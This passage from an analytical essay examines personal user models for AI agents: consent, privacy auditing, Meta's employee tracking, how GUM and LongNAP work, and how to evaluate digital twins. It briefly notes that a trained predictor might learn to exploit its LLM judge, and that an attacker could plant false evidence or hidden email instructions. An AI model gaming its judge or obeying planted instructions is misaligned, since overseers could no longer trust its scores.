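Consent can also weaken as people get used to being watched. In the five-day trial, two of the five participants sometimes forgot that the system was recording. One of them wondered at first whether to be careful about what they said, but no longer cared after a day. A third participant stayed aware of the recording throughout and called it "kind of scary". Two wanted to keep a version of the system running after the trial, and participants began to offer it more data.

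Shaikh and colleagues connect this to the privacy paradox, the observation that people say they value privacy but give it up for a benefit. People who share more get better suggestions, which encourages them to share even more. The participants may have made an informed choice once they saw how useful the system was, or they may have stopped thinking about the risk. The study had only five participants, all of whom knew the researchers directly or through acquaintances, so it can't show which. A recorder that regularly showed Dana what it had collected, and stopped unless she renewed her consent, would at least make her think about the risk again.

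Agreeing to be observed is also different from agreeing to let an agent act on one's behalf. Dana, for example, let her agent read the accounting program but not use it. But it takes little technical work to go from observing to acting. The NAPsack team also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's predictions to an agent that carries them out.

### Contextual integrity and the Audit module

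Some information should stay out of the user model even if Dana has agreed to the recording in general. One way to decide which is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which sharing information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting where people share it. Dana can tell her doctor about an illness, and the doctor can tell a specialist, but neither should tell Miller. A fixed list of "private" subjects can't make this distinction, because the information is the same each time.

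The general user model has an Audit module based on this theory. When a new observation arrives, the module retrieves what the system has already inferred about the user's attitude to privacy. A language model then assesses whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it is about, who receives it, and whether the user model should have it. If the user model should not have it, the module blocks the observation before the system derives any propositions from it. For example, if a professor has never shared login details with anyone, the module should block the observation when he types his banking password.

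In the email study, the 18 participants judged 180 propositions from the full system and flagged seven (just under 4%) as violating their privacy preferences. One participant, who flagged two, was surprised that the system had named some of their friends. Another flagged three and complained about the claim drawn from a phishing email, though that claim was more an error than a breach of privacy. None of the propositions contained a credit card number, phone number or address.

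At the same rate, a store of 3,000 propositions about Dana would contain more than 100 such violations. The study didn't compare the system with a version without the Audit module, so it doesn't show how much the module contributed. Only the owners of the inboxes could object, not the friends whom the system named.

The module uses what a person already shares to infer what they would accept, but sharing something with a friend doesn't mean they want a computer to store it. In the five-day trial, the module allowed inferences on sensitive topics because one participant had read about them and discussed them with others. That participant wanted the module to apply stricter standards than a person's behaviour implies, and wanted to be able to audit it. The problem gets worse as people get used to the recorder and forget it, because they will show it more and the module may treat that as permission.

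### The people on the other side of the screen

Miller has not agreed to any of this. Dana's mail contains his complaint and his prices and shows his bad temper, and a proposition about how she treats him also describes him. The participant who asked for stricter standards also praised a moving plan that the system had drawn up partly from a conversation with a roommate about their budget. The plan was useful because the system had also read the roommate's messages.

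In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, covers such cases. It requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but Dana's client mail is business. She wouldn't necessarily need Miller's consent, because the regulation allows people to process data for a legitimate interest unless the other person's rights outweigh it. She would generally have to tell him that she was processing his data, and he could object or ask for a copy of it. That copy would probably have to include what the system had inferred about him.

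To respect other people's privacy, a system could store less about them than about its user. For example, it could store "Dana writes briefly to this client" and leave out why the client was angry. This would make its predictions somewhat less accurate, since the client's anger helps predict what Dana will do about the invoice.

### Employees and their replacements

Employees are the people being modelled in the recordings, but their employer decides what happens to the data. In April 2026 Meta began to install software on its US employees' work computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, key presses and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees screens and keystrokes to train AI*). Meta wanted to teach AI models how people in general use computers, rather than to model each employee. But the software collected the same kind of evidence that is used to build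 user models, and the case shows how consent can fail.

According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. Pausing helps only when people can anticipate sensitive content, and a private message can arrive at any time.

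DIGIT reported that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told staff in May that no humans were reviewing the data, that the company removed content as far as possible and that it wasn't using the data for surveillance. An engineer then discovered that people across the company could open the data. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*. Meta suspended the programme and indicated that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. In September it was still suspended, and Meta had not explained whether it had trained any models on the data.

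An opt-out may not be enough, because employees can find it hard to refuse their employer. The European regulation's preamble warns against relying on consent where one side has much more power, and European regulators generally treat employment as such a case. Meta's employees had a particular reason to worry because the company was cutting jobs at the same time. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* predicts that other companies will also record their workers, to help build systems that might one day replace them. Supplying this data can work against employees' interests even if the company protects it well.

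A model of an employee can also remain in use after that person has left. People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026) describes a games media company in Shandong, China, where staff exchanged messages with a digital avatar of a former employee. The avatar's greeting invited them to ask questions at any time.

Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications and let his more than 1,000 employees talk to it, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He chose to build the double, and as chief executive he can presumably correct it or switch it off. An ordinary employee who leaves usually loses access to the company's systems and so can't see their double's answers to former colleagues. They would need to agree with the employer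 beforehand on who may use the double, for what, and when the company must delete it.

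## Building the model from the evidence

Dana has agreed to share her sent mail, her code history and a few days of screen recordings. The system now has to turn them into something the agent can consult before it acts on Miller's invoice. It can write sentences about her and keep them in a database. It can train a model to forecast her next actions, with a searchable memory of her past ones. Or it can adjust a language model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, until the model writes and makes choices much as Dana does. Developers can combine these designs. They need very different amounts of data, and some are far easier for Dana to correct than others.

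### Written propositions

The general user model (GUM) of Shaikh and colleagues stores its inferences as propositions written in plain English. It uses two freely available models. Qwen 2.5 VL describes screenshots in words, and Llama 3.3 writes and revises the propositions. In the released software, each proposition has a confidence score, a decay score, a version number, a written justification and links to the observations it is based on, according to GUM's *Models API Reference*.

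Suppose Dana's old emails show that Miller complained on 28 March, that she told him on 3 April the fault was fixed, and that she billed him on 4 April, a few days later than usual. Once these emails pass the Audit module, the Propose module prompts the language model to explain how they relate to Dana. The model first generates its reasoning, then a proposition based on it: "Dana delayed Miller's invoice because of his complaint."

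The model also rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the system converts this rating to a number between 0 and 1. Shaikh and colleagues ask for the rating because the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words tend to be overconfident. They instruct the model to be conservative, since the user may have looked at a program on the screen for only a second. In this example, the rating might be 4, because a short holiday would explain the delay equally well.

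In September Dana delays another client's invoice, and Propose writes a similar sentence about that. The Retrieve module now has to find the old one. It ranks stored propositions with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words, gives rare words more weight and corrects for length. It then adjusts each score for age and picks results one at a time, so that they don't all repeat each other:

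score = 0.5 × adjusted relevance − 0.5 × similarity to the closest result already picked

A proposition with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 scores −0.05. One with a relevance of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.1 scores 0.2, so it ranks higher. Finally, a language model labels each result as identical, similar or unrelated to the new proposition. Word matching is fast enough for the hundreds of searches that each observation can require, but it may miss a proposition about "billing" when the new one mentions "invoices".

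The Revise module gives the language model both propositions, with their reasoning and observations, and prompts it to write a replacement. The model might write "Dana holds invoices while a complaint is open" and raise the confidence to 7, or 0.7. If Dana then bills Miller during a complaint, Revise can lower the confidence. If she also writes to him "as agreed on the phone", Revise can instead change the proposition to "Dana holds invoices until she has settled the complaint with the client." The system also turns user feedback, such as a thumbs-down on a suggestion, into a sentence and treats it as another observation.

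No fixed rule determines the new confidence. In the paper's example, the system observed someone looking at ice cream recipes while writing and later sending some of them to a colleague during a meeting. The proposition about each event had a confidence of 6. Revise merged the two into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

For comparison, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will hold next time as (k + 1) / (n + 2), where k is the number of times it held in n cases. A pattern that held in two out of two cases gets 0.75, and it takes 18 out of 18 to reach 0.95. A language model can use background knowledge that this rule ignores, so a higher estimate may sometimes be justified, but two observations are weak evidence for a score of 10.

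The email study is more reassuring because its confidence scores were fairly reliable overall. Removing retrieval left the propositions about as accurate but made the confidence scores much less reliable. The researchers suspect that related emails often arrive far apart, so a system that compares only recent propositions misses the connection.

### How old evidence fades

The age adjustment in Retrieve is meant to let "Dana is fixing the export script" fade faster than "Dana is a consultant". The language model gives each proposition its own decay score, and the system calculates:

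adjusted relevance = relevance × exp(−decay × 2 × age in days)

Shaikh and colleagues define decay as a number from 0 to 1. They give "Author is a Ph.D. student" a factor of 1.0 and say that it decays slowly, while a proposition about debugging a memory leak gets 0.6 because it is transient. With these values, however, their formula makes the Ph.D. proposition decay faster than the debugging one.

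| Decay | Relevance left after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13.5% | 0.00008% | practically 0 |
| 0.6 | 30.1% | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 81.9% | 24.7% | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 98.0% | 86.9% | 54.9% |

The rest of the paper gives mixed evidence on whether a high decay score means fast or slow decay. In the ice cream example, the two original propositions have decay scores of 4 and 2, and the firmer habit that replaces them has a score of 1. That fits the formula, in which a low score means slow decay. But the prompt that rates the assistant's suggestions, which have their own decay score, defines 10 as useful for a long time.

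GUM's documentation doesn't specify which end of the decay scale is slow. The software stores decay as a whole number, and the query function in the *Core API Reference* has no decay setting. The simplest explanation is that the researchers described the scale backwards when they introduced it.

A developer who followed both the description and the formula would build a system that forgets permanent facts first. To avoid this, the developer can either state in the prompt that a low score means slow decay, or keep the description and replace "decay" in the formula with "1 − decay". With the second change, a fact with a factor of 1.0 would never fade, and one with a factor of 0.6 would fade to 45% after a day.

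Even with the direction settled, the formula lowers relevance too fast for Dana's work. If the lowest score of 1 becomes 0.1, a proposition about her monthly invoices has only 0.25% of its relevance left when the next invoice is due. For it to keep half its relevance after 30 days, the decay value would have to be about 0.012. The documented query function returns only three propositions by default, so one ranked this low will probably never reach the agent. The paper describes an option to search without decay, which an agent should use for anything that happens monthly or yearly.

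Mem0, a commercial memory service, handles age differently. According to its *Memory Decay* documentation, age can reduce a memory's score to 0.3 times its original value but no further, and a memory gets a small boost each time a search returns it. This would protect Dana's invoicing habit, but it would also keep reinforcing a mistaken belief as long as searches returned it.

In the Lumière prototype for Excel, Horvitz and colleagues had experts judge how long certain actions should count as evidence of a user's current goal and how quickly that evidence should weaken. Experts could do this for the menus of one program, but not for every sentence a system might write about Dana, so the general user model uses a language model instead.

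When checking whether a habit has changed, it may be better to count occasions than days. If Dana used to hold invoices while a complaint was open, three invoices sent during open complaints are good evidence that she has changed. The system can't learn how she treats complaints from thirty days without an invoice.

### A predictor that learns from what happens next

A general user model describes Dana, and another model uses that description to predict what she will do. LongNAP, which Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues trained on the captioned phone recordings, directly predicts a person's next eight actions from their last 16. Each action covers about 15 seconds, so the model uses roughly four minutes of activity to predict the next two minutes.

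Suppose Dana reads Miller's complaint and opens his draft invoice. LongNAP would work in two phases.

1. **Reason to retrieve.** The model writes a first guess about the situation, such as "A client has complained and his invoice is due, so the user may send it." It uses this text to search a memory in which each entry pairs earlier observations with the reasoning the model wrote about them at the time.
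2. **Reason to predict.** The search returns an entry that reads "Put off the invoice until the fault was fixed." The model revises its reasoning and lists the actions it now expects: Dana closes the invoice, opens the export script and runs it on Miller's file.

The memory lets the model use a detail straight away, even if it has appeared only once. If Dana sees a meeting at two on her calendar, the prediction should reflect it before anyone retrains the model.

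Training needs no labels from the user, because her next actions show how accurate each prediction was. The model makes four attempts at each prediction. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares them with what the user did next and gives each a reward from 0 to 1. A reward of 0.5 means the actions are broadly the same, though some details or their order may differ. The training method, GRPO, then makes attempts above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If the rewards are 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, so the first attempt becomes more likely and the last two less likely.

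The reward applies to the whole attempt, so the model learns what to search for as well as what to predict. The reasoning from the best attempt goes into the memory. The researchers train on the data in date order, so that the memory grows as it would in real use, and they empty the memory after each pass. They also withhold, shuffle or drop some search results at random, which generally keeps the model from failing when it starts again with an empty memory.

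The reward measures only whether the model predicted Dana's behaviour, so an agent that carried out the predictions would copy her procrastination too. The two-minute forecast also leaves out most decisions that matter to her, such as whether to keep Miller as a client. The researchers can lengthen the forecast, but they leave testing other lengths to future work.

Acting on the predictions would create another problem. If an agent opens the export script for Dana, she may carry on with the repair because the script is in front of her. Her next actions then no longer show what she would have done on her own, and a system rewarded when its predictions match her actions will learn from its own influence. The experts who watched Excel users in the Lumière study made the same mistake.

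### Changing the weights for one person

LongNAP also changes a model's weights. The researchers trained a separate version for each of 20 people, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original model as it was. Their method, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to a large matrix of weights, W:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter for that matrix contains only 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many. A company could therefore keep one large shared model and a small file for each customer.

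Gwern wants to go further and continuously train a model on its user's words. In the method he favours, dynamic evaluation, the model predicts the next word of each new text and adjusts its weights according to its errors. He argues that a model with fixed weights wastes its user's corrections. If Dana spends an hour explaining how she handles complaints, none of it carries over to the next session unless other software saves a note. Every note takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once, and a search for old notes may fail if nobody knows what to search for.

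He also thinks that examples in the context window mostly help a model find an answer it already learned in training. On this view, the more a person differs from the people in the training data, the more they gain from changes to the model's weights. He speculates that a model retrained in this way would be harder to trick with instructions hidden in an email, because it would treat the email as something to read and would have learned what its user wants.

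Training a model on new material can destroy its older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Gwern considers this largely solved for large models if developers mix in a little general text, which he thinks may add as little as 5% to the cost. Adjusting the weights takes about twice as much computation as producing a prediction, so continuous training at least triples the cost of using the model. Gwern would also run several models side by side and treat their disagreements as a sign of uncertainty. He estimates that three would cost more than six times as much as one fixed model, though by his own figures it would be at least nine times. He suggests budgeting over $1,000 a month.

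The LongNAP experiments support him in part. Versions trained on one person's data predicted what that person did next with an average similarity score of 0.38, 39% above the best competitor, Gemini with retrieval. When the researchers trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, its lead fell to 13%. They suspect that weights specific to one user are especially effective. Gemini supplied LongNAP's rewards and graded the test, which favours LongNAP, but two of the researchers also preferred LongNAP's predictions when they compared them by hand.

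Ordinary fine-tuning on the same recordings did much worse, averaging 0.21. The same base model scored 0.18 with no personal data beyond the latest actions and 0.20 when it could look up past examples. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.20 to 0.40 for one very predictable participant, but slightly worsened predictions for several others. Two weeks of a person's actions are therefore too little data to make plain fine-tuning worthwhile for most people, at least with a model of this size. LongNAP's advantage must come largely from its memory, its reward or both, but these scores don't show how much each contributes.

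Gwern himself cites evidence against simple fine-tuning. Models generally use a fact better when it is in the context window than when it is in their training data. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) reports that models can fail to learn negations from training, so a model trained on "Dana never offers Miller a discount" might come to associate her with discounts. Models can also learn a fact in only one direction. After training on "Miller's bookkeeper is Ruth", a model may be unable to say whose bookkeeper Ruth is.

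He attributes this to the model memorising each sentence in a single form and recalling it only when a question matches that form. He proposes having a language model rewrite Dana's records as paraphrases, questions and commentary before training, and cites work by Lampinen and colleagues (2025) in which such rewriting helped close the gap. But the rewriting adds another step at which a model can misread Dana. If that model interprets a short email to Miller as a sign of dislike, its guess becomes training data alongside her own words.

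Gwern's prototype will use about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. If Dana has sent 5,000 emails of 100 words each, she has about three megabytes. Gwern expects later versions to work for people who have written little, with the help of well-chosen questions, but he hasn't reported any results yet, even from the prototype.

### What Dana can read, edit and remove

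| | Written propositions | Predictor with a memory | Weights trained on her writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | One day of recordings or 200 emails in the trials | Two weeks of phone use, or about 9,100 actions, in the experiments | Unknown, with Gwern starting from about 1 GB |
| When a new fact takes effect | When the system next revises its propositions | At once through the memory, later through training | After more training, and not reliably |
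| Can Dana read it? | Yes | The memory but not the weights | No |
| Can she edit it? | Yes, one sentence at a time | The memory, in principle | Only by training on corrections |
| Can she remove one fact? | Yes, if the evidence goes too | From the memory but not from the weights | Only by retraining without it |

Written propositions are the easiest to correct, but deleting one may not be enough. The system stores observations separately, so if Dana deletes "Dana avoids Miller" but her emails to him remain, the system can infer it again the next day. To prevent that, it would have to delete those observations or keep a note not to make the inference, and the note would record what she wanted to hide.

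Deleting the sentence may also leave behind conclusions the system has already drawn from it, such as that Dana would like a colleague to take over Miller's work. Kobsa wanted programs to withdraw such conclusions when they lost their support. GUM's documentation describes links that connect propositions to observations and links that group the revisions of a proposition, but none that record that one proposition led to another. A developer who wanted to delete these conclusions along with the sentence would have to add such a link.

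LongNAP's memory also contains readable text, but correcting an entry doesn't change what the adapter learned from it. An adapter trained on Dana's mail contains no sentences. She can delete the whole file, and with it everything the adapter learned about her, but she can't open it and remove only Miller. Gwern mentions the difficulty of making models unlearn things as a sign that large models retain what they are taught. This retention helps the agent keep its coding ability, but it also makes a private fact hard to remove.

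Written propositions suit decisions about invoices better than an adapter does. Two years of monthly billing produce only 24 invoices to Miller, and few of them coincided with a complaint. That is far too little data to train on, but Dana can state or correct the rule in one sentence. An adapter is better suited to her writing style, because she has sent thousands of emails and a proposition such as "two lines, no greeting" misses most of what makes them sound like her. This division is a judgement based on how the designs work, since the LongNAP experiments didn't include a comparison with a general user model.

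### The first days and later changes

Every design starts with little evidence about the user. In the five-day trial of the general user model, the assistant recorded for 24 hours before making any suggestions, and participants could enter some personal details when they installed it. A day is enough to learn which project someone is working on. But if Dana installs the system on the last working day of the month, it will record her sending invoices for hours and may infer that she is a bookkeeper. Her old mail is a better starting point because it covers two years of billing, and asking her a few questions about her current clients would show which parts of it are out of date.

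A predictor can start with patterns learned from other people. The LongNAP version for new users uses the same weights for everyone but keeps a separate memory for each person, so Dana would start with an empty memory and a model trained on other phone users' behavior. Its early predictions would resemble the stereotypes used in older systems, so the agent should ask her more often until the memory fills up.

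Changes in Dana's life cause the opposite problem, because the system then has plenty of evidence that is out of date. Suppose she drops Miller, takes a part-time job and stops answering clients on Fridays. The general user model can revise the proposition "Dana works for clients five days a week" if Retrieve finds it when the new evidence arrives. With the decay formula on, a proposition from last month may rank too low to find, so the system adds a new one and leaves the old one uncorrected. A later search without decay could then return both. The system should therefore ignore age when it searches for contradictions, even if it considers age when searching for information for the agent's next task.

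A change in Gwern's schedule takes longer to show up in the model's weights. If developers retrain the model on Gwern's log and treat every entry equally, two years of five-day weeks will outweigh one month of Fridays off. Keeping the dates in the training text would help the model distinguish the old schedule from the new one. Making recent entries count more would also help, but it would weaken what the model learns about habits that haven't changed.

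Some changes are temporary. If Dana's father falls ill and she turns down work for six weeks, the system can't know in the first week whether she is retiring. It could save "Dana is turning down new work" as a separate proposition that fades quickly, without changing the older one about how she chooses projects. The evidence may also be false, and an attacker could have planted it. Shaikh and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm anything that seems out of character. Asking Dana "Are you turning down new work for now, or for good?" would also tell the system whether she is retiring, and she could answer in a few seconds.

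## Testing whether the model predicts the person

Suppose the finished model forecasts, with a confidence of 0.7, that Dana will hold Miller's invoice while his complaint is open. What she does with one invoice can't show whether the model is accurate, because a correct forecast could be luck and a forecast made with 0.7 confidence will sometimes be wrong. She needs a held-out test, which compares many forecasts with what she did in cases that weren't used to build the model. She also needs to know how well a model with no information about her would have done on the same cases.

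### A test on Dana's invoices

The test takes five steps.

1. Choose a decision with a clear outcome. Here it is whether Dana sends an invoice on the day it falls due or holds it back.
2. Split the record by date. From two years of invoices, the system could build the model on the first 15 months, use the next three to adjust its settings, and keep the last six for the test.
3. For each invoice in the test, give the model only the evidence that existed on the due date, and record its forecast as a probability.
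4. Forecast the same invoices with simpler methods, called baselines, that know little or nothing about Dana.
5. Compare the scores and check whether the probabilities match how often the forecasts came true.

Training and test data have to be split by date because later records can reveal earlier outcomes. For example, an April email thanking a client for waiting for the March invoice shows that the invoice was late, so a model trained on it would no longer be predicting what happened in March. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues split their phone recordings by date, training LongNAP on each person's first two weeks, checking its progress on the third and testing it on the fourth.

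Three baselines are useful in Dana's case. One predicts what the average consultant would do, which is to send the invoice. Another repeats whatever Dana did with that client the month before. The third is the same language model with the facts of the case but no information about Dana. Suppose she has ten clients, so the last six months contain 60 invoices, and that she sent 48 on time and held 12. The results might look like this:

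| Method | Correct, out of 60 | Held invoices it foresaw, out of 12 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consultant | 48 (80%) | 0 | 0 |
| Dana's last action | 42 (70%) | 3 | 9 |
| Language model without personal data | 48 (80%) | 2 | 2 |
| Model of Dana | 54 (90%) | 9 | 3 |

A method can reach 80% accuracy here just by always giving the same answer. The model of Dana predicted nine of the 12 exceptions and the average consultant predicted none, so the model's overall lead of ten points understates what it has learned.

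The Brier score tests the probabilities. It is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.9 adds 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The simplest comparison is a forecaster who gives the same probability every time. If an event happens in a share b of cases and the forecaster always says b, the score is:

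b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

For Dana's invoices b is 0.8, so the constant forecast scores 0.16. If the model of Dana scores worse than that, the agent would do better to use the average than the model's confidence. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, since it assigns a probability of 80% to an outcome that occurs 80% of the time, but it treats every invoice the same. To score well, forecasts must vary with the case as well as match the outcomes on average.

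### True statements with poor confidence scores

Shaikh and colleagues tested the general user model twice. In the email study, participants marked 76% of propositions about themselves as true, and the system's confidence had a Brier score of 0.17. In the five-day screen trial, 79% of propositions were true and the Brier score was 0.28. The researchers call the system well calibrated in both cases, but they don't compare its scores with those of a constant forecast.

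| | Email, 18 people | Screen, 5 people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of propositions that were true | 76% | 79% |
| Brier score of the system's confidence | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Brier score of always forecasting that share | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Brier score of always forecasting 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The confidence scores did about as well as the constant in the email study, given the paper's margin of error of 0.03, but clearly worse in the screen trial. A forecaster who didn't know in advance that 79% of the propositions in that trial would be true could have reused the 76% from the email study and also scored 0.17.

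The errors came mostly from underconfidence, meaning that the system gave low scores to true statements. For example, if 79% of statements are true and a system rates every one of them at 0.45, its Brier score is 0.28. Shaikh and colleagues consider underconfidence ideal in a user model, because an overconfident one might wrongly assume that it knows what the user prefers. This is reasonable for an agent that acts only above some confidence threshold, but the agent will keep asking Dana about things it has already worked out. If she lowers the threshold to stop the questions, the agent will also act on some things it has only guessed.

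Developers can correct underconfidence if higher-rated propositions are true more often. If statements rated 0.4 turn out to be true 75% of the time, for instance, developers can rescale the ratings to match. There is some evidence of this ordering in the email study, where every proposition with the top score was true. A newer language model might also produce better ratings than Llama 3.3 did. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests stated confidence on general questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, the same rate as in the email study, but had a better Brier score of 0.103. Rating statements about a private individual may be harder.

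The samples were narrow. Participants in the email study had a median age of 26 and came mostly from a university, and those in the screen trial all had personal links to the researchers. The researchers expect the results to apply best to technical users who are familiar with AI. The researchers chose propositions in the email study from across the range of confidence, so 76% is not the share of all the system's propositions that were true.

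A more basic limitation is that participants judged descriptions of themselves, not forecasts. One participant marked as correct a proposition that they knew investing carries risks, including the possible loss of money, but most adults know that. A simple control would have been to show each participant some propositions about somebody else. If participants had agreed with 60% of those, their 76% agreement with propositions about themselves would be much less impressive.

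### Predicting the next two minutes

LongNAP forecast the next eight actions of its 20 phone users. In the test week, a language model judge rated 17.1% of its predictions as well aligned with what the person did, meaning a score of at least 0.5 out of 1. When the model made 20 predictions for each case, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases. An agent couldn't use that improvement, because it wouldn't know which of the 20 predictions to follow.

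How closely the 20 predictions agree does provide a measure of the model's confidence. In the cases where they agreed most closely, 26% of single predictions were well aligned. This is a real achievement, because eight actions on a phone can go in thousands of directions. But an agent that carried out only LongNAP's most confident predictions would still depart substantially from what the person was about to do in about three cases out of four. The measure also only ranks cases by confidence, so it doesn't give Dana a probability that she could compare with the outcomes.

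The scores vary partly because some people are easier to predict than others. LongNAP's two highest averages, both 0.46, were for the two participants whom Gemini also predicted best without any training on their data. One of them was the participant who used the phone almost entirely for surveys. The study had no baseline that simply repeated the person's recent actions. Such a baseline might do well for someone who spends ten minutes scrolling through one app.

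LongNAP's lead over Gemini shrank to 13% on new users, and for two of the five it merely matched Gemini. It averaged about 0.26 across all five, whereas versions trained on those people's own data averaged 0.38.

### What the judge measures

The Gemini model that supplied LongNAP's training rewards also gave all these scores, and a score of 0.5 again means that the predicted and actual actions are broadly the same. In one example, a person opened a dashboard of experiment results, clicked on a chart and switched to another program. A prediction that the person would open the dashboard, adjust a chart and inspect the results scored 0.6, and a prediction that they would watch music videos scored 0.

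This kind of judge can recognise that "opened the invoice" and "clicked on the invoice file" mean the same thing, which a program that counts matching words would miss. But a similarity score doesn't measure how much a wrong prediction matters. Suppose the model predicts that Dana will open Miller's invoice, check six lines and send it, but after checking the lines she saves it as a draft instead. Seven of the eight actions match, so the score would probably be high, even though the action that doesn't match is the only one Miller would notice.

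The judge also compared the predictions with captions that another Gemini model had written, not with what actually happened on the phone, so an error in a caption could make a correct prediction look wrong. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues acknowledge that in longer training runs a model might learn to exploit the judge.

When two of the researchers compared 300 pairs of predictions by hand, LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons, in line with the judge's scores. They disagreed with the judge about the order of two lower-ranked models. The judge scored the ordinary fine-tuned model slightly above the same base model with retrieval, but the researchers preferred the one with retrieval, which won 45% of its comparisons against 29.5% for the fine-tuned model. The judge therefore seems reliable only for large differences. A developer who used such a judge for Dana's agent should have Dana mark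 a sample of the cases it scores, and should score actions with serious consequences separately.

### The 85% figure

Another line of research tests digital twins, which are models meant to answer or act as one particular person would. Its best-known result comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The language model GPT-4o then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions themselves twice, two weeks apart.

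The study became known for twins that were 85% accurate. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, 85% was not the rate at which twins and people agreed. It is a normalised accuracy, which divides that rate by the person's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = agreement between twin and person / agreement between the person's first and second answers

The twins matched about 68% of people's answers, and people matched about 80% of their own, a ratio of 85%. In the current version of the paper, which drops 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, GPT-4o scores 83% with the interview alone and 86% with survey answers added.

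Dividing by consistency is reasonable because if Dana changes one answer in five within two weeks, nobody can expect a model to match them all. But the result is easy to misread, because a high score is possible without knowing anything about the participants. Always picking the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of their answers, which is a normalised accuracy of 75% when divided by their consistency of 79.5%. A clearer measure is how much of the distance between 59.3% and 79.5% a twin covers. With interviews and surveys, GPT-4o reached 68.3%, which is about 45% of that distance.

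A model can also be right more often than the person is consistent. Suppose Dana holds an invoice in 80% of cases with an open complaint, chosen at random. She then makes the same decision in two such cases 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "hold" is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 118% (80/68). For a given raw accuracy, dividing by consistency raises the model's score more when the person is less consistent.

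The results on economic games, in which participants divided real money, illustrate the problem. The interview twins' average error was about the same as guessing the average player's choice for everyone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) nevertheless lists a normalised score of 0.66 for them, which could be misread as meaning that they captured two thirds of what could be known. Park and colleagues now report raw agreement in the main text, next to people's own consistency.

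### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built a larger public test, *Twin-2K-500*. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions covering personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They held back 88 of the questions, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgement and from a pricing study, and asked them again later to measure how consistently people answered. The twins scored about 72% on these questions. People scored 81.7% when their later answers were compared with their earlier ones, so the twins' score was about 88% of people's own. These scores give partial credit for close answers. If Dana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the scale and scores 83%.

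In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing news, and included the baselines that the first study had lacked.

| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
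| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twin hundreds of a person's answers made it barely more accurate than giving it none, and no more accurate than giving it a few facts such as age, income and party. The answers helped more with correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others also had twins that gave higher answers. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while their twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one, but the twins put the two people in the right order. That order may be what a social scientist needs, but Dana's agent has only one user and has to predict her actual answer.

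The twins' errors were also systematic, and some of the biases would matter to an agent. On questions with correct answers, the twins tended to be right even where their humans were wrong. A twin of Dana might spot an error in the tax line that she would miss, so an agent relying on it would put too much trust in her approval. The twins' answers also showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern about targeted advertising than those of the people they represented, so an agent using a twin to guess whether Dana would mind something could conclude too readily that she wouldn't. The twins also seemed to favour socially desirable answers, so Dana's might well report that she answers clients the same day even if she doesn't.

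These results came mainly from GPT-4.1. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found at best modest performance.

### The newest results

In November 2026 Park and colleagues published a new analysis of their interviews with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o.

| What the model knew | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 60.4% |
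| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 68.3% | 72.8% |

With both sources, Opus closed about two thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. Personal data improved both models by the same amount, about 12 points, so the newer model can't be the main reason these twins look so much better than those at Columbia.

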